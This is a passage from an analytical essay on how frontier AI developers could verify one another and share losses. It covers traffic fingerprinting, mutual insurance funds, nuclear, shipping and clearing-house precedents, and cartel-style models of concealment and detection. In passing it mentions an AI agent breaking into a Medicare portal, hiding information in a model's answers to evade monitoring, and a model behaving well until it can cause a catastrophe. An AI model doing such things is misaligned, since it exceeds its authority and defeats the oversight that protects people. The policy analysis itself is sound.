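Compute accounting also misses much of what partners in a pool want to know. It could reveal a secret training run, but a break-in to steal a model's weights uses almost no computing power, and a known but unfixed flaw uses none. When an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, its computing operations would have fitted under a heading such as "agent testing".

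Recording the traffic would help more with such incidents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a data center and the outside world and fingerprints everything that passes. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. It can later pick some and require the owner to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where software checks the data without showing them to the verifier. If the owner has misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

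A device like this has to satisfy both an owner that fears spying and a verifier that fears cheating. Cankaya and colleagues propose splitting the light in the optical cables, so that each side can watch what the other's equipment sends but cannot interfere. Neither side then has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

The design would remove one of the worst problems auditors face when investigating incidents, which is that a company may have destroyed the evidence. If an agent broke into an outside system over the monitored connection, the fingerprints of that traffic would survive, and a company that had deleted the transcript could not answer a challenge about it. Someone would still have to recognize the break-in among the rest of the outgoing traffic.

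The design cannot prevent secret work inside a data center and only makes it hard to get the results out. Owners could still hide information in a model's ordinary-looking answers, and the scheme assumes that guards and inspections rule out any other connection. Cankaya and colleagues believe that it could serve sites with more than 100,000 chips and that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. They have not yet tested it on real hardware.

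To find undeclared sites, Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, supported by satellite images, suppliers' records and intelligence agencies. Companies have no spies or satellites of their own, so a pool of developers would depend more on suppliers. A chip maker's sales records could show how many chips a member bought, but they may not cover developers such as Google that design their own chips.

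Two groups reviewed all these tools in July 2025, both with agreements between governments in mind. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, were cautiously optimistic. They estimated that engineers could design and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, and that a few years of serious effort might make rules for data centers verifiable. Their plan includes a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together, where software can check each side's committed data without revealing it to the other. Baker and colleagues warned that most of the technical methods could be evaded until researchers made substantial progress, but thought that whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner.

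Harack and colleagues also judged that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because the institutions that run such projects normally give their members enough information. This is encouraging for the bridge powers' plan to build models together, but it does not easily apply to companies that keep their own data centers and share only some of what is in them, because each company's hidden risks would lie mostly outside the shared institution.

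The tools have advanced since then, but not enough for partners to rely on them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still described the methods as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing. Some of that testing has begun. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that uses network monitors on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the rack's calculations to check them. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a second test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results even when they are unfavorable to the technology.

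## Sharing losses through a fund that members own

Auditors and network monitors can test what a developer declares. The managers of a shared loss fund can also look at how much each developer will pay for cover. A company that expects a costly accident values cover more than one that doesn't. Well-designed charges can therefore lead companies to sort themselves by risk, but if the charges are badly designed, the safe companies leave the fund.

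Such a fund is usually a mutual, so any surplus goes back to its members.

### What a flat charge does

Suppose developers A, B and C have exposures of $10 million, $40 million and $100 million a year, and a fund charges each of them the average, $50 million. Besides paying for losses, cover lets each developer keep less cash in reserve, which is worth another $20 million a year to it. Each will therefore pay up to its own exposure plus $20 million.

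| Members | Charge | Most that each would pay | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 30, 60, 120 | A |
| B, C | 70 | 60, 120 | B |
| C | 100 | 120 | Nobody |

When A leaves, the average exposure of the remaining members rises to 70 million. That is too much for B, so B leaves too, and C has to pay for its own accidents. If the fund could charge each developer its true exposure, all three would stay and gain 20 million each.

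The outcome changes if cover is worth 45 million to each developer. A will then pay up to 55 million, so it accepts the charge of 50 million and everybody stays. A still overpays by 40 million, but cover is worth more to it than that. If cover were worth less than 40 million, A would leave. So a fund can survive without information about each member's risk if its members have no good alternative.

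### Charges that reveal risk

A fund that cannot see its members' risks can offer them a choice of *deductibles*. A deductible is the part of a loss that the member pays. In 1976 the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed how such a choice can separate safe customers from risky ones.

Suppose each developer's exposure comes from a possible billion-dollar loss, with an annual chance of 1 percent for A, 4 percent for B and 10 percent for C. Partial cover gives a proportional part of the 20-million benefit. The fund offers three policies (all figures are in millions of dollars):

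| Deductible | Fund pays on a 1,000 loss | Annual charge | Gain to A | Gain to B | Gain to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | −70 | −40 | 20 |
| 800 | 200 | 8 | −2 | 4 | 16 |
| 950 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

C does best with full cover, B with the middle policy and A with the largest deductible. The charge for each policy equals the expected payout to the developer that picks it, so the fund breaks even on average. Its managers also learn each developer's exposure from its choice, without inspecting anyone.

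The safest developer pays for this with its cover. A gets only 50 million dollars toward a billion-dollar loss, because a more generous cheap policy would attract B and C. The three developers gain 25 million between them instead of the 60 million they would gain if everyone's risk were known. (Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that competing insurers may have no stable set of policies to offer. A mutual without competitors avoids that problem.)

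A developer chooses a policy based on its own estimate of its risk, which may be wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence among the biases of frontier AI companies. If C thinks its risk is 1 percent, it will pick the same policy as A. A startup that could not pay 950 million dollars might also choose the largest deductible, since bankruptcy would spare it most of the bill. The fund would have to ask for collateral before treating that choice as evidence of low risk.

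Audits are another way to keep members honest, and the fund can save money by auditing only when someone makes a claim. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied contracts in which one side sees the outcome and the other must pay to check it. In the simplest version, the cheapest contract requires a check only when the payment depends on the report. A loss fund following this rule would audit every claim above the deductible, and would neither pay nor audit below it.

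With the three developers as members, the fund would expect 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.15 losses a year, each of a billion dollars. If an investigation costs $5 million, investigating only when a member makes a claim costs $0.75 million a year on average, compared with $15 million for investigating all three every year. The fund can also refuse to pay a member that lied when it joined, which gives applicants a reason to tell the truth.

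The weakness of a pool is that it depends on somebody making a claim. If a contaminated dataset from C damages A's model, C may lose nothing and have no reason to report it. A pool should therefore let the injured partner make the claim, and the audit should examine the company where the harm began.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured investigation before settling a major claim. Investigators would reconstruct what an AI agent did, look for causes in its training and design, and ask whether managers ignored warnings from earlier tests. In cyber insurance, according to the paper, companies have hidden such findings for fear of creating evidence of negligence.

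Charges can also depend on a member's past losses, as they do in car insurance, but rare disasters make this slow. Take a new member that is equally likely to have any of the three exposures:

| Record | Fair annual charge |
|---|---|
| No record yet | $50 million |
| One clean year | $48.5 million |
| Ten clean years | $37 million |
| A billion-dollar loss in the first year | $78 million |

A safe developer would still be paying more than three times its exposure after a decade. Charges based on near misses would adjust faster but would give members a reason to stop logging near misses, so the fund would need audited loss records.

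A fund can also collect most of its money after a loss, through *calls* on members. If the three developers split every loss equally, each still pays 50 million dollars a year on average, and A still wants to leave. If they split losses in proportion to exposure, A pays 6.7 percent of each one, B 26.7 percent and C 66.7 percent. This is fair, but the members need to know the exposures. Calls give members a reason to watch each other, because under an equal split, one partner's billion-dollar accident costs each of the others 333 million dollars. The arrangement fails if a member cannot pay its share when called.

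### Funds that already work

Nuclear plants, ships and derivatives traders share losses in ways that use several of these remedies.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | What other members see | What a bad finding costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear mutual (NEIL) | Teams from an industry institute, INPO, including engineers from other plants | How plants compare, in private | Higher premiums and pressure from other chief executives |
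| Price-Anderson Act | The liability insurers; separately, the federal regulator | Nothing through the scheme itself | A surcharge on the first layer of insurance only |
| Shipowners' clubs | Club surveyors, alongside the societies that certify ships | Little about each other's ships | Higher fees, required repairs or refusal of cover |
| Clearing houses | The clearing house's risk staff, every day | Their own collateral demands and the fund's totals | More collateral within hours, or forced closure of trades |

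**Nuclear plants.** In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. A year later they set up what became Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a member-owned insurer that covers damage to members' plants and the cost of long outages. NEIL can require members to contribute up to ten times their annual premium. According to Trout, an owner must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium.

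INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak openly, and it relies mainly on peer pressure, which has not always been enough. In one case Trout describes, INPO got two of a plant owner's top executives removed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Shared reputation can also make members secretive. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other plant owners pressed for a settlement.

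US reactors have since become much more reliable. They produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. But over the same period regulators tightened their rules and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much INPO and NEIL contributed.

There is better evidence that nuclear insurers can measure risk. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a separate pool of insurance companies that covers harm to the public, inspects each site and adds surcharges for poor results. Its ratings correlate with INPO's normally private safety index. Trout also cites a 1981 analysis of premiums, which implied that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers'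 figure more accurate.

The **Price-Anderson Act**, a US law of 1957, governs compensation for the public after a nuclear accident. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of funding: about $500 million from insurers, then about $13 billion from the nuclear industry as a whole, then the government. Reactor owners fund the second layer through *retrospective premiums*, which they pay only after an accident whose damages exceed the first layer. The maximum premium is the same for every large reactor, more than $130 million, however well its owner runs it.

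The reasoning about the three developers implies that safe owners should leave such a scheme, but their operating licenses require them to take part. This requirement prevents adverse selection, but the second layer provides no information about which reactors are dangerous.

Shared liability also did less than one might expect to make owners watch each other. Congress added the retrospective premiums in 1975, but the owners founded INPO only in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. The premiums were small then, at most $5 million per reactor, and no accident has triggered them. Insurers paid the Three Mile Island claims, about $71 million, entirely from the first layer.

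**Shipowners' clubs.** In *protection and indemnity clubs*, shipowners insure each other against liability for injuries, collisions, pollution and damaged cargo. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) dates the first club to 1855, a year after a British law exposed owners to new liabilities that ordinary insurers did not want to cover. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and all of them share any claim above $10 million. Their joint reinsurance (insurance for insurers) covers up to $3.1 billion per claim, and extra payments from members could raise the total to about $9 billion.

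A shipowner with a bad record cannot easily get a lower price by changing clubs, because the clubs' agreement generally bars a new club from undercutting the old club's price for the first year. The European Commission investigated whether this and other rules limited competition, and closed the case in 2012 without finding a violation. AI developers that wanted a similar rule would face the same question from antitrust authorities.

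Afroze credits the clubs with substantial improvements in safety but gives no measurements. Tanker spills of more than seven tonnes fell from about 79 a year in the 1970s to about six a year in the 2010s. But the clubs had already existed for more than a century by the 1970s, which suggests that newer measures, such as double hulls and port inspections, caused much of the decline.

**Clearing houses.** Derivatives traders have a hidden-risk problem like the one in a pool. A trader with $8 billion might promise to pay $5 billion to each of four partners if the same event occurs. Each partner sees one promise that the trader can afford, but the trader would owe $20 billion in all. Viral Acharya and Alberto Bisin analyzed this problem in *Counterparty Risk Externality* (2014). Each new promise makes the earlier ones less likely to be paid in full, but the earlier partners can't see the new promise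 or charge for the added risk.

A clearing house stands between the two sides of every trade it handles, so its staff can add up each member's positions. It requires each member to post *margin*, collateral that grows with the member's own risk. If a member fails, the clearing house covers the losses first with that member's margin, then with that member's contribution to a shared *default fund*, then usually with some of its own money, and only then with the other members' contributions.

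When the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the London clearing house LCH closed out trades with a face value of $9 trillion and used only about a third of Lehman's margin. But in 2018, one power trader's losses at Nasdaq's Swedish clearing house exceeded his margin and used up €107 million of a default fund that other members had paid into.

These cases show that the fund can protect members, but they don't show that trading became safer. An AI pool could likewise make the developer that caused a loss pay first. It could also register promises, so that a developer could not pledge the same spare computing power to four partners. But market prices reveal a loss on derivatives within a day, and no similar signal reveals that a thief has copied a model's weights.

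### What ordinary insurers cover

Frontier developers could try to buy insurance instead of forming their own fund, since some ordinary AI risks are insurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. It found 14 products and endorsements that expressly cover some AI losses. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against declines in model performance, while Armilla emphasizes false answers and broader AI liability. The paper relies mostly on public descriptions, so it records what insurers say they cover, which may be more than they would pay for.

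Much of the remaining exposure falls under policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this *silent coverage*, and many now want to remove it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has published exclusions for generative AI. Afroze quotes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley that applies to any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence".

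Catastrophes are harder to insure than everyday mistakes. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few to offer catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual price of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. He expects no offers much above $500 million.

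By July 2026 the insurance market was far from covering the risks that frontier developers pose to each other. Trout and colleagues believed that explicit AI cover worth billions could exist by 2030 if insurers coordinated, but they advised insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at AI model suppliers. Three suppliers account for more than 80 percent of business use, so one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Excluding these losses makes sense for an insurer, but they are the ones for which a frontier developer would most need cover.

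### Proposals for an AI mutual

Trout wants governments to require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Developers could not use a *pure captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would do little to curb the parent's optimism or rush to compete.

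He expects these terms to lead developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies create a joint pool, as US nuclear insurers did with ANI, and developers would probably pay more. Either way, one specialized insurer would inspect all the leading developers and could spread the cost of safety research among them. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, which would help with inspections but would risk exposing members' secrets to their rivals' staff.

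Trout prefers a mutual partly because most of the clearest cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research. His proposal depends on liability law. If courts hold a company liable only when it falls below industry standards, a single insurer can save money by keeping those standards low. He therefore favors *strict liability* for some catastrophes, meaning the developer pays whether or not it was careless.

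Trout and colleagues proposed in 2026 that frontier developers insure one another through a *group captive*, an insurer that several companies own together. Catastrophe bonds could add money from investors, who would lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happened. If a disaster bankrupted one developer, the others could owe part of the remaining compensation. The government would cover the largest losses and could demand security measures in return. Some contributors to the proposal work at insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though their employers do not necessarily endorse it.

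Afroze proposes mutuals modeled on the shipping clubs, with separate pools for finance, health care and hiring. Their members would be companies that sell or use AI, not frontier developers specifically. Organizations above a certain size would have to join, for example any that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Each pool might pay the first $50 million of a claim, share the part between $50 million and $500 million with the other pools, and buy reinsurance for anything above that. Victims would not have to prove fault, but a pool could recover its payments from a member that had concealed a known flaw.

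All three plans need someone to define a covered event. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which considers nuclear insurance as a model for AI, predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity should get. A fund would need definitions at least as precise as those in a good loss record, because payouts would depend on them.

### Would it work with so few members?

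Insurance works best when many independent members share losses. Suppose each member has a 5 percent annual chance of a billion-dollar loss. For a company on its own, the standard deviation of its yearly cost, a measure of how much that cost varies, is about 218 million dollars. Sharing losses equally among three independent companies reduces each company's figure to 126 million, and sharing among six reduces it to 89 million. With 95 members, about the number of reactors in the US nuclear industry, it would fall to 22 million.

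A small fund is more likely to inspect its members well. Trout reports that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, and a frontier mutual would have only a handful of customers, all with policies far above that limit. In a fund of six, each member would also bear a sixth of a partner's loss, compared with about 1 percent in a fund of 95, so it would have more reason to care what its partners were doing.

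Correlated losses are a more serious problem, because a fund shared by companies with the same flaw offers little protection if that flaw harms them all at once. If six members each had $2 billion of cover and all suffered the maximum loss together, the fund would owe $12 billion while all its owners were in trouble. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

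Raising outside money through catastrophe bonds would bring back the hidden-risk problem, because investors would also have to judge risks that developers understand better than they do. These bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market. Trout and colleagues therefore treat losses above about $50 billion as nearly uninsurable for private companies and leave the most extreme losses to governments. A government guarantee can also encourage carelessness, and they cite evidence that the US terrorism insurance program has done so.

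No fund can compensate for human extinction, and any fund must cap its payouts. Trout replies that work to prevent insurable catastrophes should also reduce the chance of worse ones. That is plausible for stolen weights or weak containment, which can lead to disasters of many sizes. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it has the means to cause a disaster too large to insure.

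### Pricing without much history

Insurers have little loss data for frontier AI, and it goes out of date quickly. The nuclear premiums are encouraging because insurers priced a rare disaster before seeing many. Trout finds that insurers usually cope with hazards they have thought of, even when the probabilities are uncertain. In 2017, for example, the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet US cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4 percent of premiums that year. Insurers do badly with hazards nobody has considered, such as attacks on the scale of those of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion.

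*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also discusses the doubts of Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, that insurers can price one AI company's risk relative to another's. Trout answers that insurers can still charge by size and type of business, which would discourage reckless expansion, and refuse cover to companies without basic safeguards. But charging by size would not reveal hidden risk. If A and C are equally large, they pay the same, and A has the same reason to leave as under the flat charge. A fund that prices this crudely therefore needs compulsory membership or inspections good enough to tell A from C.

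### Companies that don't need the money

Trout puts the most cover that any company can buy at about $20 billion and concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay that much for an accident without going bankrupt. In 2025 he was less sure about startups, including Anthropic, but Anthropic has since signed computing contracts worth many times the $2 billion of cover he proposes.

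For companies like these, cover may be worth much less than the 40 million dollars that keeps A in the fund. Trout's first reply is that barring pure captives would remove the easiest alternative, though a legislature would have to pass that rule. The second is that developers share a reputation, as nuclear plants do, so an accident at one could bring public anger and strict regulation down on them all. A mutual can reduce that danger through inspections even if its members never need its money. The nuclear industry acted on this reasoning only after an accident, so it is doubtful that AI companies would act on it beforehand without government pressure.

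### Who can end up worse off

Even a fund that charges everyone fairly on average can hurt some of its members. Denuit, Flores-Contró and Robert (2026), in *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance*, studied pools in which each member pays a fixed fraction of every claim. They prove that joining never raises any member's long-run chance of running out of money if three conditions hold:

- Each member's average cost stays the same as it was alone.
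- Members' claims follow the same pattern apart from their average size.
- No member's average share of a partner's claim exceeds its own average claim.

The proof also assumes that members' claims are independent.

In one of their examples, three members each lose 20 units a year on average. The first has two claims of about 10 units, the second has five of about 4, and the third has 40 of about half a unit. If they split all losses equally, each still pays 20 units a year on average. But the third member now pays more than 3 units whenever the first has a claim, and its chance of ruin rises. A developer with many small incidents could be in this position if it joined a partner whose rare failures were enormous.

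In another example, a member's claims are small on average but occasionally huge. The member gains by joining, but at higher levels of reserves its steadier partners become more likely to be ruined. A fund that measured only exposure would miss this danger because it does not show up in the averages. Its managers would also need to know how large a member's worst losses could be.

Side payments between members can correct an unfair split of losses. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (Blier-Wong and Lauzier, 2026) separates the question of who bears the losses from the question of who pays whom for joining. If all members are risk-averse and value risk in money, there is always a set of payments under which no member or group of members would do better by leaving. A newcomer can still make existing members worse off, even when it makes the pool more valuable overall. The paper therefore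 studies rules that members can write into the founding contract, such as dividing the gains in proportion to the risk each member brings. Under certain conditions, that rule ensures that no existing member is worse off when another company joins.

The calculations assume that each member's risk is known. If C passes itself off as A, the fund will admit C on A's terms, and the side payments meant to compensate C's partners will be far too small.

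## Keeping cooperation going when partners see only noisy signs

If C passes itself off as A when a pool forms, its partners may still find out over the following years. C also has a reason to be honest, since partners who catch it can refuse to work with it again. But they will seldom have proof. A break-in at C may come from carelessness or bad luck, and a year without incidents may mean that C is safe or that it hides things well. Economists call it *imperfect monitoring* when partners see only noisy signs of each other's conduct.

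Much of the theory comes from the study of price-fixing cartels. Each member promises to sell less to keep the price high, but can profit by secretly selling more. Cartels are illegal, so members can't sue a partner that breaks its promise, and they have to make cheating unprofitable themselves.

### Price wars that nobody started

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. The price falls when a member overproduces, but also when demand is weak. The members therefore agree on a trigger price. They all hold back production while the price stays above it. When the price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of weeks and then resume cooperating.

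A firm that overproduces earns more right away but makes a price war more likely. The cartel holds together if the profit from producing slightly more is exactly offset by the expected loss from that added risk. Nobody then cheats, so every price war punishes innocent firms. The firms know this, because each can work out that its partners had no reason to cheat. They still start the price war, because cheating would become profitable if they ever forgave a low price.

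In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel therefore has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars, even though every member keeps the agreement. The figures are close to Porter's estimates for a US rail freight cartel in the 1880s.

A pool that stopped all data sharing for ten weeks after each contaminated batch would waste its members' money in the same way. The firms in Green and Porter's model have no alternative, because they sell identical goods in one market and cannot punish one firm without hurting the rest. AI developers can usually punish one company alone, for example by cutting off its access, if they know which company to suspect.

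### Signs that point to someone

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) covers repeated dealings in which all the players see the same noisy signals. It shows that if the players are patient enough and the signals are informative enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure on its own. The main condition is that one player's misconduct must never produce exactly the same pattern of signals as another's.

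Suppose developers A and B each supply half of a shared dataset, and a tester finds planted documents in it. If nothing shows who supplied them, the pool can't tell whether A or B was careless. It can only punish both, for instance by closing the dataset, which hurts everyone. If each batch carries its supplier's cryptographic fingerprint, the pool can make the supplier of the bad batch compensate the other. The money stays among the members, so a false alarm does much less harm to the pool as a whole.

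Like the folk theorem for conditional disclosure, this theorem allows many outcomes, and partners still have to agree on one. A particular company also can't learn from the theorem whether it is patient enough.

### Signs that only one partner sees

Cooperation is harder when partners see different signs. Suppose A notices something odd about C's models while B notices nothing. If A stops cooperating with C, B may think that A is breaking the agreement. A can foresee this, and may also reason that C had no motive to cheat, so A is tempted to ignore the sign. If A and B each have an independent 10 percent chance a year of a false alarm about an honest C, they will disagree about C in 18 percent of years.

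In 1998 the economists Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima showed that communication can solve this problem under suitable conditions. The players report what they have seen, which creates a public record that everyone can act on. Player A's report affects how B and C are treated but not how A is treated, so A gains nothing by lying.

In a deal between only two companies, A and B, such as a compute lease, any fine that B pays on A's word must go to a third party, or A would profit from accusing B. They could send such fines to an independent safety research fund.

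But the argument has a serious gap among competitors, because A may win C's customers if the pool expels C. A can therefore profit from a false report even when the pool pays it nothing. AI developers would need outside evidence for accusations against each other as well as for what they report about themselves.

### When honesty pays

A simple model shows how good the evidence has to be. Each year, a member receives a benefit *b* from the pool. It can also gain *g* by concealing something, such as a break-in that would be expensive to report. If it conceals something, its partners detect this with probability *p* and expel it permanently. If it is honest, they expel it by mistake with probability *q*. Both probabilities come mainly from audits.

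The *discount factor*, *d*, is what a dollar next year is worth to the member today. It reflects impatience and the chance that the relationship will end for some outside reason.

Let *V* be the value of membership to an honest developer. It receives *b* this year, and with probability 1 − *q* it starts next year in the same position. So

*V* = *b* + *d*(1 − *q*)*V*, which gives *V* = *b* / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).

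Concealment brings in *g* but lowers the member's chance of staying from 1 − *q* to 1 − *p*. Honesty pays if the gain is no greater than the expected loss:

*g* ≤ *d*(*p* − *q*)*V*.

For a hypothetical developer with *b* = $20 million, *g* = $35 million, *d* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.02, membership is worth 20 / 0.118, or about $169 million. Honesty is more profitable than concealment if *p* − 0.02 is at least 35 / (0.9 × 169), or about 0.23. The partners can therefore keep this developer honest if they detect at least about 25 percent of concealments.

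If an auditor finds 40 percent of the incidents in a company's log but hidden incidents are half as easy to find, *p* is only 20 percent. The company then gains by concealing incidents, even though 40 percent is well above that threshold.

An auditor can usually catch more by being quicker to accuse, but then more honest members suffer. With the same *b*, *g* and *d*:

| Audit | Concealments caught | Honest members accused | Detection needed | Value of honest membership |
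|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% | 2% | 25% | $169 million |
| Stricter | 50% | 10% | 47% | $105 million |
| Very strict | 80% | 30% | over 100% | $54 million |
| Stricter, confirmed by a second independent audit | 25% | 1% | 22% | $183 million |

The very strict audit catches the most concealment but is the only one that fails to deter it, because honest members expect to be wrongly expelled so soon that they have little to lose by concealing risks. A second audit fixes most of this problem by removing nine out of ten false accusations, but only if the two auditors err independently.

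Long-lasting evidence, such as a tamper-evident log, also helps because it lets partners discover a concealment years later. The analysis so far has assumed that a concealment not discovered in its first year never will be. If discovery remains possible, even a small chance each year adds up. A developer with a single incident to hide would be honest if partners had about a 3.5 percent chance each year of discovering it. For a developer with something new to hide every year, the chance would need to be about 11 percent a year for each hidden incident, because after the first concealment it has less to lose from the next.

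How much a company gains by hiding a problem matters as much as the chance of detection. With *d* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.02, even certain expulsion cannot deter a company from hiding something when doing so is worth more than about 150 million dollars, or seven and a half times the yearly benefit. A company that could save a billion dollars by hiding a theft of its weights would not be deterred by losing access to a modest information exchange, but it might be deterred by losing a data center that its products depend on.

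### When the future is short

The same detection rate deters much less when the developer cares less about the future:

| Discount factor | Value of honest membership | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $290 million | 15% |
| 0.9 | $169 million | 25% |
| 0.8 | $93 million | 49% |
| 0.7 | $64 million | 80% |
| 0.6 | $49 million | no rate is enough |

At a discount factor of 0.6, a developer that conceals a risk gains 35 million dollars and expects to lose only about 29 million (0.6 × 0.98 × 49), even if it is certain to be caught. Better audits cannot deter concealment when the discount factor is below about 0.65.

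If the interest rate is 5 percent, a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 sees about a 5 or 6 percent chance each year that the relationship will end for outside reasons. With a factor of 0.6, it sees a chance of about 37 percent. No healthy company would have a factor that low just from impatience about money, but a developer might if it expected the next model to decide the race and leave its partners irrelevant.

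In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) considered it speculative that AI development has such an endpoint. But the honesty condition depends on what the companies themselves believe. If their leaders come to expect an endpoint, cooperation can fail years before anyone knows whether they were right.

Cooperation is even harder to sustain when an agreement has a fixed, known end date. In the last year nobody fears expulsion, so partners conceal risks whenever they benefit from doing so. Honesty in the year before then earns no reward, and by the same reasoning cooperation can fail in every earlier year, back to the first. Partners can avoid this by renewing the agreement well before it expires.

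A developer that expects a catastrophe whatever it does also discounts the future more, so it has less reason to be honest. But if its own concealment would make the catastrophe more likely, the added risk deters it from concealing. If concealment adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that ends the relationship, the deterrent is roughly as strong as a 5-point increase in the chance of detection. This works only if the developer recognizes the risk, and a company rushing to release a model may not.

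Askell and colleagues list five factors that help AI companies cooperate, and most of them fit the formula. Large shared gains raise *b*, and a small advantage from betraying others lowers *g*. Large shared losses from mutual betrayal make the alternative to cooperation worse, and limited losses from being betrayed make a company more willing to join. The formula leaves out the fifth factor, trust between developers, because it assumes that a member expects its partners to cooperate as long as it does. A company that expects its partners to cheat anyway gives up little by cheating first.

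### Choosing the penalty

Expulsion deters strongly, but it is a poor way to treat the innocent. In a pool of six honest members with a 2 percent false-alarm rate, there is an 11 percent chance of wrongly expelling somebody in the first year. Milder penalties protect honest members better but require better detection. For the developer with a discount factor of 0.9:

| Penalty | Detection needed | Value of honest membership |
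|---|---|---|
| Permanent expulsion | 25% | $169 million |
| Ten-year suspension | 35% | $179 million |
| Five-year suspension | 53% | $186 million |
| Three-year suspension | 77% | $191 million |
| One-year suspension | no rate is enough | $196 million |
| Fine of $100 million each time | 41% | $182 million |
| Warning, then expulsion | no rate is enough | $195 million |
| Fine of $50 million, then expulsion | 59% | $188 million |

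A warning alone fails because the developer can conceal once, keep the $35 million, and behave well afterwards. Graduated penalties work only if the first one costs the developer money. A pool could still respond to a first alarm by ordering a closer inspection, and fine the developer only if the inspection confirms concealment.

A fine can go to the other members, whereas a suspended member's benefit is lost, an advantage of fines that the table does not show. But a member will leave if the fine exceeds what membership is worth to it, so unless members post security, the pool cannot collect more than about 169 million dollars. A fine of that size deters exactly as well as expulsion.

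A deposit removes this limit and also helps when the cooperation may end soon. Suppose the developer with a discount factor of 0.6 places 100 million dollars with a neutral holder and forfeits it if its partners detect a concealment. A detection rate of about 60 percent is now enough to deter concealment, whereas no rate was enough without the deposit. Clearing houses rely on collateral for much the same reason. The developer must not be able to withdraw the deposit until its partners have had time to check for concealment.

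Deposits also make threats more believable. If SpaceX really gets a third of its revenue from Anthropic, it would hurt itself badly by evicting Anthropic over a suspicious sign, and Anthropic knows that. Partners who depend on each other are tempted to forgive, and a member that expects forgiveness has less reason to be honest. If the holder of a deposit pays it out automatically, the company that would be hurt by punishing its partner no longer has to decide whether to do so.

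Members can also decide individually to leave. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) describes computer simulations in which players could "walk away" from partners that cheated them. Cooperating but leaving cheats did better than any other strategy tested, including tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move. Cheats did better only when finding a new partner was easy, since they could then move from victim to victim. Frontier developers have few possible partners, so a cheat would soon run out of victims. But the victims would also have trouble finding a replacement, and they can leave only if they detect the cheating.

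### Cartels that audited their members

Some real cartels faced a harder problem than the one Green and Porter studied, because sellers negotiated privately with each buyer and members could not observe each other's prices or sales. In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011), Harrington and Skrzypacz used European Commission decisions to show how these cartels coped.

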